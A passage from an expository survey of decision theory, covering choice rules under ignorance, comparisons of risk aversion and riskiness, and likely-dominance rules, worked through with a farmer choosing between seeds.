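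The regret rule has a weakness: adding an option the farmer rejects can change her choice between the others. If the merchant offers a third seed, which pays 70 in a dry year and nothing otherwise, she would not sow it, because her regret after a wet year would be 100. But it raises the best dry-year payoff from 40 to 70, so the largest regret for high-yield seed rises to 60, while for hardy seed it is still 40. She therefore switches from high-yield to hardy seed. The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious objection.

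A new option can be a good reason to change one's choice among the old ones. Luce and Raiffa describe a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon rather than risk a bad steak. The waiter then mentions that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs. The diner detests both, but he takes them as a sign of a good restaurant and changes his order to steak. The new options gave him evidence about the state, which here is the quality of the restaurant, whereas the third seed gives the farmer no evidence about the weather.

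Comparing actions only two at a time would remove the influence of the third seed, but it can leave no best action. Suppose actions A, B and C pay (10, 3, 0), (0, 8, 3) and (5, 0, 9) in three states. A beats B because its largest regret is 5, while B's is 10. B beats C by 6 to 8, and C beats A by 5 to 9. Luce and Raiffa use a case with these regrets to show that pairwise comparisons can form a cycle.

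The Hurwicz rule violates convexity whenever it puts some weight on the best payoff. Suppose one action pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and another pays the reverse. With a weight of 1/4 on the worst payoff, each scores 3/4. A coin toss between them has an expected payoff of 1/2 in both states, so it scores only 1/2, although it always selects one of two actions the chooser likes equally. Luce and Raiffa think the objection is strong. The reply on Hurwicz's behalf is that an optimist may enjoy looking forward to a payoff of 1, and the coin toss weakens that prospect.

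Equal weights violates column duplication. Suppose the farmer's almanac divides dry years into those with a dry spring and those with a dry summer, and both seeds pay the same in either kind as they did in a dry year:

| | Dry spring | Dry summer | Normal year | Wet year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy seed | 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 47.5 |
| High-yield seed | 10 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 42.5 |

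She now sows hardy seed. She has learned nothing about the weather, and no payoff has changed. Only the list of states is longer.

### Why no rule meets every requirement

The first three axioms in the table conflict once we also accept symmetry and the axiom that an action paying more in every state ranks higher. We can demonstrate this with the farmer's payoffs. By column linearity, we can subtract 10 from both dry-year payoffs, 50 from both normal-year payoffs and 60 from both wet-year payoffs. That leaves (30, 0, 0) for hardy seed and (0, 0, 40) for high-yield seed. Symmetry and row adjunction imply that moving a payoff from one state to another makes an action neither better nor worse, so (0, 0, 40) is as good as (40, 0, 0). Subtracting 30 from the first column leaves (0, 0, 0) for hardy seed and (10, 0, 0) for high-yield seed. A few more steps of the same kind spread the 10 evenly over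 the three states, so high-yield seed pays more in every state and ranks higher.

For any two actions, this procedure cancels matching amounts until only the difference between their totals is left, so the action with the larger total wins. This is the equal-weights rule. But once the dry year counts as two states, the same steps start from (30, 30, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 40), and hardy seed wins 60 to 40. The column duplication axiom forbids this reversal, so no rule can satisfy all of the axioms.

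Which axiom to give up is a matter of judgment. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, considers row adjunction particularly important and column duplication not important at all, and therefore favours equal weights. Combining the rules does not solve the problem either. Luce and Raiffa construct a case in which maximin, a Hurwicz rule and equal weights rank three actions in three different orders, and a majority vote among the rules again produces a cycle.

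### When only the best and worst payoffs matter

Hurwicz thought that someone in complete ignorance should not care how finely the states are divided, so he kept column duplication. In a series of notes in 1951, he asked what other rules this allowed. He and Kenneth Arrow later published a tidier version of the answer in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1972). They showed that if the ranking of actions does not depend on which others are available, labels and duplicated states make no difference, and no action ranks below one that it dominates, then the ranking can depend only on each action's worst and best payoffs.

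Pettigrew (2020), in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, gives a short proof that can be applied to the payoffs of the high-yield seed. With two states, an action that pays (10, 100) is as good as one that pays (100, 10), because the states' labels make no difference. If the second state is split in two, the actions become (10, 100, 100) and (100, 10, 10), and they must still be equally good. Relabelling the states turns the second action into (10, 10, 100), so (10, 10, 100) is exactly as good as (10, 100, 100). The high-yield seed pays (10, 50, 100), which lies between them, so it is as good as both, and its normal-year payoff is irrelevant.

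Many rules fit this result, including one that chooses the action with the highest worst payoff and breaks ties by the best payoff. Two of Milnor's axioms, continuity and the requirement that choices not depend on the unit or zero point of utility, leave only the Hurwicz family. If convexity replaces the second axiom, only maximin is left.

The argument relies on moving payoffs between states, so it loses its force when that is impossible. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, consider a firm whose profit in any recession is lower than its profit in any boom. No profit can occur in both states, so symmetry cannot be used to compare the states. A rule that ignores recessions and chooses the action with the highest worst payoff in a boom then satisfies all the axioms that Milnor used for maximin. Puppe and Schlag show that some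 overlap between the payoffs possible in different states restores the result, if the chooser also satisfies one further condition on how she treats risks that do not depend on her choice. The case for maximin in the farmer's problem therefore assumes that money in a wet year is comparable to money in a dry year.

A similar result holds even without a list of states. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, consider choosers who know only the set of results each action might have. Under two simple axioms, again only the best and worst results matter. But without a table of payoffs in each state, choosers can't always tell whether one action dominates another. If one action gives 4 or 2 and another gives 3 or 1, the first may give more in every state, or it may give 2 exactly when the second gives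 3.

### Maskin and the states that tie

Rules that use only the best and worst payoffs conflict with the idea that a state should not affect the choice if both actions pay the same in it. Suppose the farmer adds a fourth state, a hailstorm that leaves her with 5 whichever seed she has sown and so gives her no reason to prefer either. The worst payoff is now 5 for both seeds, so maximin no longer favors hardy seed. A Hurwicz rule with any weight on the best payoff now favors high-yield seed, because its best payoff is 100 and hardy seed's is 60.

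In *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, Maskin (1979) assumed that ties cancel, meaning that adding a state where all the actions tie must not change the choice. He also required dominance, symmetry, continuity, a consistent ranking, and independence from the unit and zero point of utility. The only rule that satisfies all these axioms is to give every state equal weight.

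Maskin also thought it "a bit odd" to reject probabilities while describing preferences with utilities that come from choices between lotteries. Without such utilities, only the order of the payoffs is known, so regrets and averages have no meaning. Maskin proved that in this setting, if the chooser distinguishes enough different outcomes, only two rules satisfy dominance, symmetry, a consistent ranking and the cancelling of ties. *Lexicographic maximin*, or leximin, compares the worst payoffs, then the second-worst if those are equal, and so on. The other rule starts from the best payoffs instead. Adding an axiom that rules out the most extreme optimism leaves only leximin.

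Leximin handles the problems above well. In the hailstorm case the worst payoffs tie at 5, so the farmer compares 40 with 10 and sows hardy seed. She also prefers the improved hardy seed, which pays 55 in a normal year, to the ordinary one, whereas maximin and the Hurwicz rules leave her indifferent. But splitting a state in two can change leximin's ranking. It ranks (10, 100) and (100, 10) equally, but after the second state is split it prefers (10, 100, 100) to (100, 10, 10).

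### The splitting objection applies to every plausible rule

For decades, the standard objection to equal weights was that the resulting ranking depends on an arbitrary list of states. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that this objection would apply to every plausible rule. The Arrow–Hurwicz axioms, he notes, imply that (10, 10, 100) is as good as (10, 100, 100), although the second pays more in one state and never pays less. This contradicts the principle that a dominating action is strictly better. He proves that no rule can be transitive, rank two actions independently of the others available, treat a swap of payoffs between two states as neutral, rank dominating actions as strictly better, and ignore the splitting of states. He finds the first four conditions compelling, so he concludes that every plausible rule must be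 sensitive to splitting.

Maximin and the Hurwicz rules are weak on dominance, though they do rank an action higher if it pays more in *every* state. The economist Ken Binmore, whose criticism of equal weights Gustafsson is answering, required no more than that. Someone who cares only about avoiding disaster might accept the weakness, and *Characterizing cautious choice* (Mosquera, Borm and colleagues, 2008) defends maximin in this spirit. But it also shows that with infinitely many states, maximin can even permit an action that pays less than another in every state, if the payoffs of both fall towards the same floor. The farmer loses nothing by sowing the improved hardy seed, so indifference between it and the ordinary one is hard to defend.

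Luce and Raiffa had suggested repairing Hurwicz rules by deleting dominated actions first. The repaired rule is no longer transitive. It ranks (10, 10, 100) equally with (100, 10, 10), and (100, 10, 10) equally with (10, 100, 100), but ranks (10, 100, 100) above (10, 10, 100).

Pettigrew, who noticed the same contradiction independently, gives up insensitivity to splitting instead. In *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, he weights each payoff by its rank, from worst to best. If all the weights are positive, a dominating action is always strictly better. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the farmer scores hardy seed at 47.5 and high-yield seed at 42.5. Equal weights gave the same scores after the dry year was split, so the scores now depend on the choice of weights as they did earlier on the choice of states.

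The problem would disappear if there were one correct list of states. Gustafsson considers counting two states as different only if some possible action has different outcomes in them. He admits that this would probably create an enormous number of states, because one can imagine a bet that depends on almost any distinction. Giving equal weight to each distinct outcome of an action, rather than to each state, also fails. Actions that pay (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) would both average 1.5, although the second dominates.

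### What the rules add to the payoffs

On the farmer's original table, each rule leads to the same choice as some belief about the weather would. Equal weights corresponds to wet-to-dry odds of 1, above the risk-neutral farmer's threshold of 3/4, and maximin corresponds to certainty of a dry year. The Hurwicz rule corresponds to odds of (1 − *w*)/*w*, which equal 3/4 when *w* is 4/7. The payoffs don't determine *w*, so two farmers with identical fields and no knowledge of the odds can sow different seed.

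*w* does not represent a belief about the weather either. After the government introduces its subsidy for dry and normal years, the maximin farmer chooses as though she were certain of a wet year, even though the subsidy does not affect the weather. She adds to the payoff table a caution about whichever state is worst. The regret rule adds a concern with what she might have had, and the equal-weights rule adds a probability for each state on a list she drew up herself. The seed merchant, who knows only the payoffs, cannot predict her choice without knowing which rule she follows.

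Luce and Raiffa report a theorem by Chernoff that shows how hard it is to avoid probabilities altogether. If a rule satisfies a set of axioms like Milnor's, none of which concerns ignorance, there is a single assignment of probabilities to the states under which every action the rule selects has the highest expected utility. This assignment stays the same when new actions become available. Only a further axiom represents ignorance. It states that the labels of the states make no difference, and it makes the probabilities equal.

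Complete ignorance is also rare. Luce and Raiffa discuss a contestant on a television quiz show who has won $32,000 and must decide whether to risk it on the $64,000 question. No one has attempted that question before, but he has seen how quickly the questions became harder, and he knows that the sponsor would look bad if the last one were impossible. The farmer, who has lived through dry and wet years, knows at least as much about the weather as the contestant knows about the question.

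## Ranking gambles by risk aversion when the probabilities are known, 1964 to 1987

Suppose the farmer concludes from years of experience that a dry year has probability 4/7, a wet year has probability 3/7, and a normal year will not happen. Each seed is then a lottery, with hardy seed giving a 4/7 chance of 40 and a 3/7 chance of 60, and high-yield seed giving a 4/7 chance of 10 and a 3/7 chance of 100. Both average about 48.6, so a risk-neutral farmer would be indifferent between them. Most people would call hardy seed safer. To define "safer" precisely, economists first had to say what makes one person more risk-averse than another.

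### Comparing people

A person's *certainty equivalent* for a lottery is the sure amount she likes as much as the lottery. Her *risk premium* is the lottery's average payoff minus that amount. For the farmer with square-root utility, the certainty equivalent is 48.1 for hardy seed and 37.1 for high-yield seed, so her risk premiums are about 0.5 for hardy seed and 11.5 for high-yield seed.

The statistician John Pratt (1964), in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, related these premiums to the shape of the utility function. Take two people with increasing utility functions *u* and *v*. Under Pratt's theorem, the following conditions are equivalent:

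- There is an increasing concave function φ such that v(x) = φ(u(x)) for every amount of money x.
- For every lottery, the second person's certainty equivalent is no higher than the first person's.
- At every amount of money, −v″/v′ is at least as large as −u″/u′ (if both functions are smooth enough to have these derivatives).

When these conditions hold, the second person is *more risk averse* than the first. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) point out in *Outside options and risk attitude* that Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya had already proved in 1934 that the first two conditions are equivalent, but had not applied the result to choice.

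The first condition implies the second. Suppose the first person is indifferent between a lottery and a sure amount *c*, so that u(c) equals the average of *u* over the lottery. Because φ is concave, applying it to an average gives at least as much as averaging its values. So v(c) is at least the average of *v*, and the second person likes *c* at least as much as the lottery. If φ were not concave, part of its graph would lie below a straight line between two of its points, and a gamble between the two corresponding payoffs would appeal more to the second person than to the first.

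The quantity in the third condition is the *Arrow–Pratt index*. It is zero for a risk-neutral person, 1/(2x) for square-root utility and 1/x for logarithmic utility, so a farmer with logarithmic utility is more risk averse than one with square-root utility. For small risks, the premium is roughly half the lottery's variance times the index. For the farmer with square-root utility, this formula gives a premium of 0.50 for hardy seed, which is almost exactly right, and 10.2 for high-yield seed, where the true premium is 11.5. Her index falls as her wealth rises, so she would pay less to avoid a given gamble if she were richer.

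The economist Menahem Yaari (1969), in *Some remarks on measures of risk aversion and on their uses*, defined the comparison by behaviour. Person A is more risk averse than person B if "every gamble which is acceptable to A is acceptable to B". We can apply this definition without knowing either person's utility function. For example, offer the farmer a choice between a sure 40 and a gamble that pays 100 if she wins and 10 if she loses. Compared with the sure 40, she gains u(100) − u(40) in utility if she wins and loses u(40) − u(10) if she doesn't. She accepts the gamble as long as the odds of losing to winning are no higher than the ratio of that gain to that loss. The ratio is 2 for a risk-neutral farmer, 1.16 with square-root utility and 0.66 with logarithmic utility, so each farmer accepts every gamble of this kind that the more risk-averse ones accept. For expected-utility choosers,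 Yaari's definition and Pratt's conditions agree, and Curello and colleagues prove that they do even when the consequences are not money.

Lecture notes by Crawford (1991), *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, apply the theorem to two risk-averse investors who divide their wealth between a safe asset and a risky one with a higher average return. The more risk-averse investor puts less into the risky asset.

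### Comparing lotteries

Yaari's definition uses only the plainest comparison of riskiness, between a gamble and a sure amount. When both options are risky, we also need to know which of them is riskier. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, compared four possible answers for two lotteries with the same average, X and Y. Y might be riskier because

1. it has the same distribution as X with noise added, where the noise averages zero whatever X pays;
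2. everyone with a concave utility function likes X at least as much;
3. it has more weight in its tails; or
4. it has a larger variance.

The first three are equivalent. To make the third precise, they defined a *mean-preserving spread*, which moves probability from the middle of a distribution towards both ends without changing the average. Y has more weight in its tails than X if a series of such spreads turns X into Y, or into a distribution as close to Y as we like.

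High-yield seed passes all three tests at the farmer's belief. Suppose she has to gamble whatever the hardy seed pays her. If she has 40, she gets 100 with probability 1/3 and 10 otherwise. If she has 60, she gets 100 with probability 5/9 and 10 otherwise. Both gambles are fair, and together they give a 3/7 chance of 100 and a 4/7 chance of 10, which is the high-yield lottery.

Rothschild and Stiglitz also gave a test that requires no search for noise or spreads. It uses each lottery's *cumulative distribution*, which gives the probability of receiving a given amount or less:

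| Amount of money | Hardy seed | High-yield seed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 0 | 0 |
| From 10 to just under 40 | 0 | 4/7 |
| From 40 to just under 60 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| From 60 to just under 100 | 1 | 4/7 |
| 100 or more | 1 | 1 |

The running total, starting from the lowest payoff, is the area by which the high-yield curve lies above the hardy curve minus any area by which it lies below. It rises to 30 × 4/7, or about 17.1, at a payoff of 40, stays there until 60, and then falls by 40 × 3/7, the same amount, to reach zero at 100. High-yield seed is riskier because the total never becomes negative and ends at zero. The final total always equals the difference between the averages.

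Two other rankings also cover lotteries with different averages. Under *first-order* stochastic dominance, the kind Allais accepted, the dominant lottery's cumulative distribution is never higher than the other's, and everyone with an increasing utility function likes the dominant lottery at least as much. *Second-order* stochastic dominance requires only that the running total of the other lottery's cumulative distribution minus the dominant lottery's never be negative. Everyone whose utility function is increasing and concave then likes the dominant lottery at least as much. When the averages are equal, second-order dominance is the same as Rothschild and Stiglitz's ranking.

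Ranking lotteries by variance can give different results from Rothschild and Stiglitz's test. Compare a lottery that pays 55 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise with an even chance of 30 or 70. Both average 50. The first has a variance of 225 and the second a variance of 400, yet the square-root farmer prefers the second (6.92 against 6.90) because the first might pay only 5. Someone to whom money above 60 is worth almost nothing prefers the first. Because these two risk-averse people disagree, neither lottery is riskier by Rothschild and Stiglitz's test. They show that some risk-averse people will disagree about any two lotteries with equal averages that the test cannot rank, and that ranking by variance always agrees with expected utility only if the utility function is quadratic.

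A ranking of lotteries does not answer every question about behaviour. If a risky asset undergoes a mean-preserving spread, an investor who holds it alongside a safe asset is worse off, but she does not necessarily invest less in it, as Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson (2004) note in *Four notions of mean preserving increase in risk*.

### When a preference survives more risk aversion

Second-order dominance cannot rank two lotteries when the riskier one has the higher average. This happens with the belief from the first section, which puts 0.3 on dry, 0.4 on normal and 0.3 on wet. Under that belief, a risk-neutral farmer sows high-yield seed and a square-root farmer sows hardy seed. We can still ask whether everyone more risk averse than the square-root farmer would also sow hardy seed.

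The cumulative distribution of lottery *a* *single-crosses* that of lottery *b* from below if there is some amount of money below which *b*'s curve is at least as high as *a*'s, and from which *a*'s is at least as high as *b*'s. Lottery *b* is then at least as likely as *a* to give a very low payoff, and at least as likely to give a very high one. *Risk Aversion over Finite Domains* (Baccelli, Schollmeyer and Jansen, 2021) describes such a spread as one that makes the bad payoffs worse and the good ones better. The single-crossing theorem says that if *a*'s distribution single-crosses *b*'s from below, and a person with an increasing utility function *u* likes *a* at least as much as *b*, then so does everyone at least as risk averse, meaning everyone with utility φ(*u*) for some increasing and concave φ. *u* itself need not be concave.

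Pease and Whitmeyer trace the result to four works. The earliest, Karlin and Novikoff's *Generalized Convex Inequalities* (1963), is pure mathematics and grew out of a fact about repeated trials. If some trials are more likely to succeed than others, the number of successes is less spread out than if every trial had the average chance. For instance, one trial that is certain to succeed and one that is certain to fail always give one success, whereas two trials with even odds can give none, one or two. The other three works are Hammond's *Simplifying the Choice between Uncertain Prospects Where Preference is Nonlinear* (1974), Lambert and Hey's *Attitudes to risk* (1979), and Jewitt's *Risk Aversion and the Choice Between Risky Prospects* (1987).

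The proof has two steps. First, we measure every payoff in units of *u* instead of money. This stretches some parts of the horizontal axis and shrinks others, but keeps the payoffs in order, so the curves still cross only once. On the new scale, the expected utility of *a* minus that of *b* is the area to the left of the crossing, where *b*'s curve is higher, minus the area to the right, where *a*'s is higher. The person likes *a* at least as much as *b*, so the left area is at least as large as the right one.

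The second step is to apply φ, which multiplies each thin vertical slice of area by the slope of φ at that point. Since φ is concave, its slope never increases from left to right, so slices to the left of the crossing are multiplied by at least as much as slices to the right. The left area therefore remains at least as large as the right area.

At the belief of 4/7 and 3/7, the hardy seed's payoffs of 40 and 60 lie between the high-yield seed's payoffs of 10 and 100, which produces the single crossing in the table above. A risk-neutral farmer is indifferent between the seeds, so every risk-averse farmer must like the hardy seed at least as much as the high-yield seed. With square-root utility, expected utility is 6.93 for the hardy seed and 6.09 for the high-yield seed.

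Yaari's comparison is a special case of single crossing. The cumulative distribution of a sure amount jumps from 0 to 1 at that amount, so it crosses any other distribution at most once. Under expected utility, someone who is less willing to give up a sure amount for a gamble is also less willing to accept any single-crossing spread. Baccelli and colleagues show that this implication can fail for people who do not maximise expected utility, including some who weight the chance of each payoff according to its rank. Two such people may be ranked by their choices between gambles and sure amounts but not by their choices between pairs of gambles.

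Hammond saw a practical use for single crossing. An adviser who knows the probabilities can sometimes use a simpler utility function in place of the client's exact one, which may be hard to work out. If the seed merchant knows that the farmer assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to dry, normal and wet, and is at least as risk averse as someone with square-root utility, he can recommend hardy seed without asking anything more. The argument also works in the other direction. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, a farmer with logarithmic utility prefers high-yield seed, and so does anyone less risk averse.

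A person's circumstances can change how risk averse they appear to be. Curello and colleagues show that gaining a fallback always makes an expected-utility chooser act less risk averse. Suppose the risk-neutral farmer has an even chance of finding winter work that would raise any payoff below 40 to 40. A payoff of 10 is then worth 25 to her on average, while payoffs of 40 or more are worth the same as before. At the belief of 4/7 and 3/7, where she was indifferent between the seeds, high-yield seed is now worth 57.1 and hardy seed is still worth 48.6.

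### When the curves cross more than once

Ross (1981), in *Some Stronger Measures of Risk Aversion in the Small and the Large*, argued that the Arrow–Pratt comparison is generally too weak when both options are risky. Partial insurance is the standard example. Suppose a farmer has an even chance of losing her crop, which would leave her with 4. If the crop survives, she ends up with 50 or 150, each equally likely, depending on the price of grain. For a premium of 1, payable whatever happens, a contract guarantees her 100 before the premium if the crop survives. With the contract, she ends up with 3 if she loses the crop and 99 if it survives.

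With square-root utility she buys the contract (expected utility 5.84 against 5.83). With logarithmic utility, which is more risk averse, she refuses it (2.85 against 2.92), because the premium takes a quarter of what she has left after a crop failure. The theorem does not apply because the curves cross twice: the insured lottery's curve is higher between 3 and 4, lower between 50 and 99, and higher again between 99 and 150. Without the premium the curves would cross only once, and every risk-averse farmer would accept the contract.

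The expected result can be restored with a stricter comparison between people, which Ross proposed, or between lotteries. Jewitt's *Choosing Between Risky Prospects* (1989) introduced a stricter comparison between lotteries called *location-independent risk*, which requires the curves to still cross only once after any fixed premium is subtracted from the safer lottery.

Single crossing also fails to chain together. In this example, adapted from Baccelli and colleagues, the entries are probabilities:

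| Payoff | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery L | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Lottery M | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Lottery N | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

L is a single-crossing spread of M, and M is a single-crossing spread of N, but the curves of L and N cross three times, so the single-crossing relation is not transitive. Rothschild and Stiglitz wanted a transitive ranking, so they allowed any number of spreads in a row and based their test on the running total instead of the number of crossings.

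### What disappears when an action becomes a lottery

All these results assume fixed probabilities, and a different belief can reverse them. Suppose floods are also possible, and a flood leaves the farmer with 5 if she sowed hardy seed and 30 if she sowed high-yield seed. If she rules floods out, the results above still hold. If she expects either a drought, with probability 5/11, or a flood, both seeds average 20.9, but high-yield seed is less spread out because it pays 10 or 30 while hardy seed pays 40 or 5. The square-root farmer now prefers high-yield seed, by 4.42 to 4.09. If she puts 0.4 on dry, 0.3 on wet and 0.3 on a flood, the curves cross twice and the theorem does not apply. Each belief needs its own check, and the merchant cannot check the farmer's belief without knowing it. Pease and Whitmeyer's later ranking avoids this problem by requiring a single crossing at every belief.

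A lottery also omits which state produced which payoff. Suppose one bet on a coin pays 0 on heads and 10 on tails, and another pays 10 on heads and 0 on tails. At even odds they are the same lottery, so no utility function can rank one above the other. If heads becomes even slightly more likely than tails, everyone who likes money prefers the second bet. At even odds, the difference can still matter to someone who already holds a ticket that pays 10 on heads. Adding the first bet gives her a sure 10, while adding the second gives her 20 or nothing. Similarly, the fair gambles that turned hardy seed into high-yield seed reproduce the high-yield seed's probabilities, but in an actual dry year that seed pays 10 for certain.

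Two actions can be identical as lotteries even when one pays more in almost every state. Suppose one bet on a fair die pays the number rolled, and another pays one more than the number rolled, except that it pays 1 on a six. Both give an equal chance of each amount from 1 to 6, but the second pays more on five of the six faces.

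## Ranking actions by which one does better in the likelier states, 1997 to 2008

A gambler offered the two bets on the die might still take the second, because it usually pays more. She would be following the *likely-dominance rule*, which ranks *a* above *b* when the states where *a* pays more are together more likely than the states where *b* pays more. Dubois, Fargier and Prade (1997) proposed the rule in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* for people who cannot put numbers on their uncertainty or preferences. To use it, a person only needs to know which of two outcomes is better and which of two events is more likely.

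A similar idea for gambles is older. In *On some ordinal models for decision making under uncertainty*, Bouyssou and Pirlot (2008) trace it to a suggestion by Weaver in 1953 and to Lopes's 1981 analysis, which compared two gambles by the probability that each turns out better than the other. They add that Blavatskyy later found experimental evidence that people choose this way.

Under this rule, the farmer sows hardy seed if she thinks a dry year is likelier than a wet one, and high-yield seed if she thinks a wet year is likelier. A normal year does not affect this choice because the two seeds do equally well in it, so her preferences satisfy Savage's P2. She also prefers the treated seed to the hardy seed, because the hardy seed does not do better in any state.

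The rule agrees with expected utility when every action pays one of the same two amounts. Every gain is then the same size, so the ranking depends only on whether *a* is more likely to do better than *b* or the reverse. With three or more amounts, gains can differ in size, and the rule can disagree with expected utility.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Dubois and colleagues give an example with six states, shown here one to a row:

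| State | Probability | *f* | *g* | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/9 | 5 | 0 | −25 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 100 | −15 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 0 | 100 | −40 |
| 4 | 2/9 | 0 | −10 | 20 |
| 5 | 1/9 | −10 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 2/9 | −10 | 10 | 0 |

Comparing the actions two at a time gives:

| Comparison | First pays more in | Probability | Second pays more in | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* against *g* | 1, 2, 4 | 5/9 | 3, 5, 6 | 4/9 |
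| *g* against *h* | 1, 3, 6 | 5/9 | 2, 4, 5 | 4/9 |
| *h* against *f* | 4, 5, 6 | 5/9 | 1, 2, 3 | 4/9 |

So the rule ranks *f* above *g*, *g* above *h*, and *h* above *f*. Whichever action the chooser picks, she prefers another one. The rule ranks *h* above *f* even though *h* loses money on average. The expected payoffs are 8.9 for *f*, 9.4 for *g* and −1.1 for *h*. Raising *f*'s payoff in state 2 from 100 to a million would not change the ranking of *f* and *h*, because *f* already does better than *h* in that state.

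The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, found the same pattern in elections: majorities can prefer one candidate to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Under the likely-dominance rule, each state acts like a voter who backs whichever action pays more there, and its probability is the number of votes it casts. Fargier and Perny give a version with three equally likely states, which looks like this with money payoffs:

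| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| *g* | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| *h* | 10 | 100 | 50 |

Each action does better than the next in two of the three states, and *h* likewise does better than *f*. All three give the same lottery, so anyone who maximises expected utility is indifferent among them.

The die gives a more extreme cycle. A third bet raises every payoff of the second by one, with 6 becoming 1, so it beats the second on five faces, just as the second beats the first. If the gambler is willing to pay a penny for each such exchange, six exchanges return her to the first bet and leave her six pence poorer.

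Sometimes one action does beat all the others, like a candidate who wins every head-to-head vote in an election. *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules* (2025) studies the rule that chooses that action, treating equally likely states as voters. The rule applies only to tables that have such an action, and the tables above have none.

### Why the rule has to take this form

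Fargier and Perny, in a paper first presented in 1999, showed that no better rule exists that uses the same information. They began with an axiom that later papers call *ordinal invariance*. If the first action in each of two pairs does better than, as well as, or worse than the second in exactly the same states, the chooser must rank the actions in both pairs the same way. For example, if she prefers (40, 50, 60) to (10, 50, 100), she must also prefer (40, 50, 60) to (39, 50, 1,000).

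The farmer's two seeds compare state by state in the same way as two bets on the weather. The first bet pays a prize in a dry or normal year, and the second pays the same prize in a wet or normal year. The first bet does better in a dry year, the two tie in a normal year, and the second does better in a wet year. Ordinal invariance therefore requires the farmer to prefer hardy seed if and only if she prefers the first bet. Savage's theory uses choices between such bets to define which event a person considers more likely, so preferring the first bet means considering "dry or normal" more likely than "wet or normal".

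The same translation works for any two actions. Fargier and Perny proved that if a person can compare any two sure outcomes and satisfies P3, then she obeys ordinal invariance exactly when she follows a likely-dominance rule. She can still decide which events she considers likelier, but not the form of the rule. Dubois, Fargier and Perny developed this result further in *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty* (2003) and published a two-page corrigendum in 2007.

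### What transitivity does to likelihood

The rule itself does not require the chooser to compare events by their probabilities, so another way of comparing them might avoid the cycles. Suppose the farmer can rent out her land under one of three contracts, with rent that depends on the weather:

| | Dry year | Normal year | Wet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Contract 2 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
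| Contract 3 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

She thinks a dry year is likelier than a normal one, and Contracts 1 and 2 pay the same in a wet year, so she prefers Contract 1 to Contract 2. She also thinks a dry year is likelier than a wet one, so she prefers Contract 2 to Contract 3. If her preferences are transitive, she must prefer Contract 1 to Contract 3. But Contract 1 pays more than Contract 3 only in a dry year, so she must think a dry year is likelier than a normal and a wet year combined. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a dry year is less likely than the other two combined. She therefore prefers Contract 3 to Contract 1, and her preferences form a cycle.

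Dubois and colleagues use an argument like this to show that, for a transitive chooser, two events that are each less likely than a third can never together outweigh it. Probabilities can work this way in special cases. State probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, cause no cycles, because each state outweighs all the less likely ones combined. In general, though, the probabilities of two less likely events can add up to more than that of the third, so a transitive chooser needs a measure that isn't additive.

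*Possibility theory*, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1978, ranks states by plausibility and treats an event as being as plausible as its most plausible state, so adding less plausible states never makes an event more plausible. The likely-dominance rule then compares the most plausible state where *a* does better with the most plausible state where *b* does better, and the chooser prefers the action that does better in the more plausible of the two. If they are equally plausible, she has no preference. Dubois, Fargier and Perny show that adding two further postulates, which they call unanimity and anonymity, forces the chooser to compare events with a *necessity measure*, which rates an event by how implausible the states outside it are. Applying this measure to the states where each action does at least as well as the other gives the same comparison.

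Indifference is still intransitive under this ranking. Suppose the farmer considers dry, normal and wet years equally plausible. High-yield seed does better than both hardy seed and improved hardy seed in a wet year and worse than both in a dry one, so she is indifferent between high-yield seed and each of the others. Yet she prefers improved hardy seed to hardy seed, because the improved seed dominates the hardy seed.

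According to Fargier and Perny, if strict preference is transitive and there are at least three outcomes, each of which the chooser likes better than the next, then exactly one group of states controls the choice. If *a* does better than *b* in every state of the group, the chooser prefers *a*, whatever happens in the other states. If *a* does better in even one state of the group, she cannot prefer *b*. Voting theorists call such a group an oligarchy. When no state is likelier than any other, the group contains every state, and the chooser prefers one action to another only if it dominates. At the other extreme, the group is a single state, a dictator.

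If indifference must be transitive as well, every state that matters must have its own place in a strict order. The chooser then decides by the first state in the order at which the two actions differ, as a dictionary orders two words by the first letter that differs. A person who thinks two states equally likely cannot use such a rule.

Weakening the transitivity requirement helps little. Fargier and Perny considered requiring transitivity only among actions the chooser could take, but the results still hold if those actions include every way of assigning three different outcomes to three relevant states. They also found that if cycles are ruled out without requiring transitivity, some state still has an absolute veto.

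### The cook's saucer

These results would matter less if the surviving rules gave good advice. Dubois and colleagues tested them on Savage's cook, who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. They ranked the six possible outcomes from best to worst:

| | Good egg | Rotten egg |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet (1st) | No omelet (6th) |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (2nd) | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (4th) |
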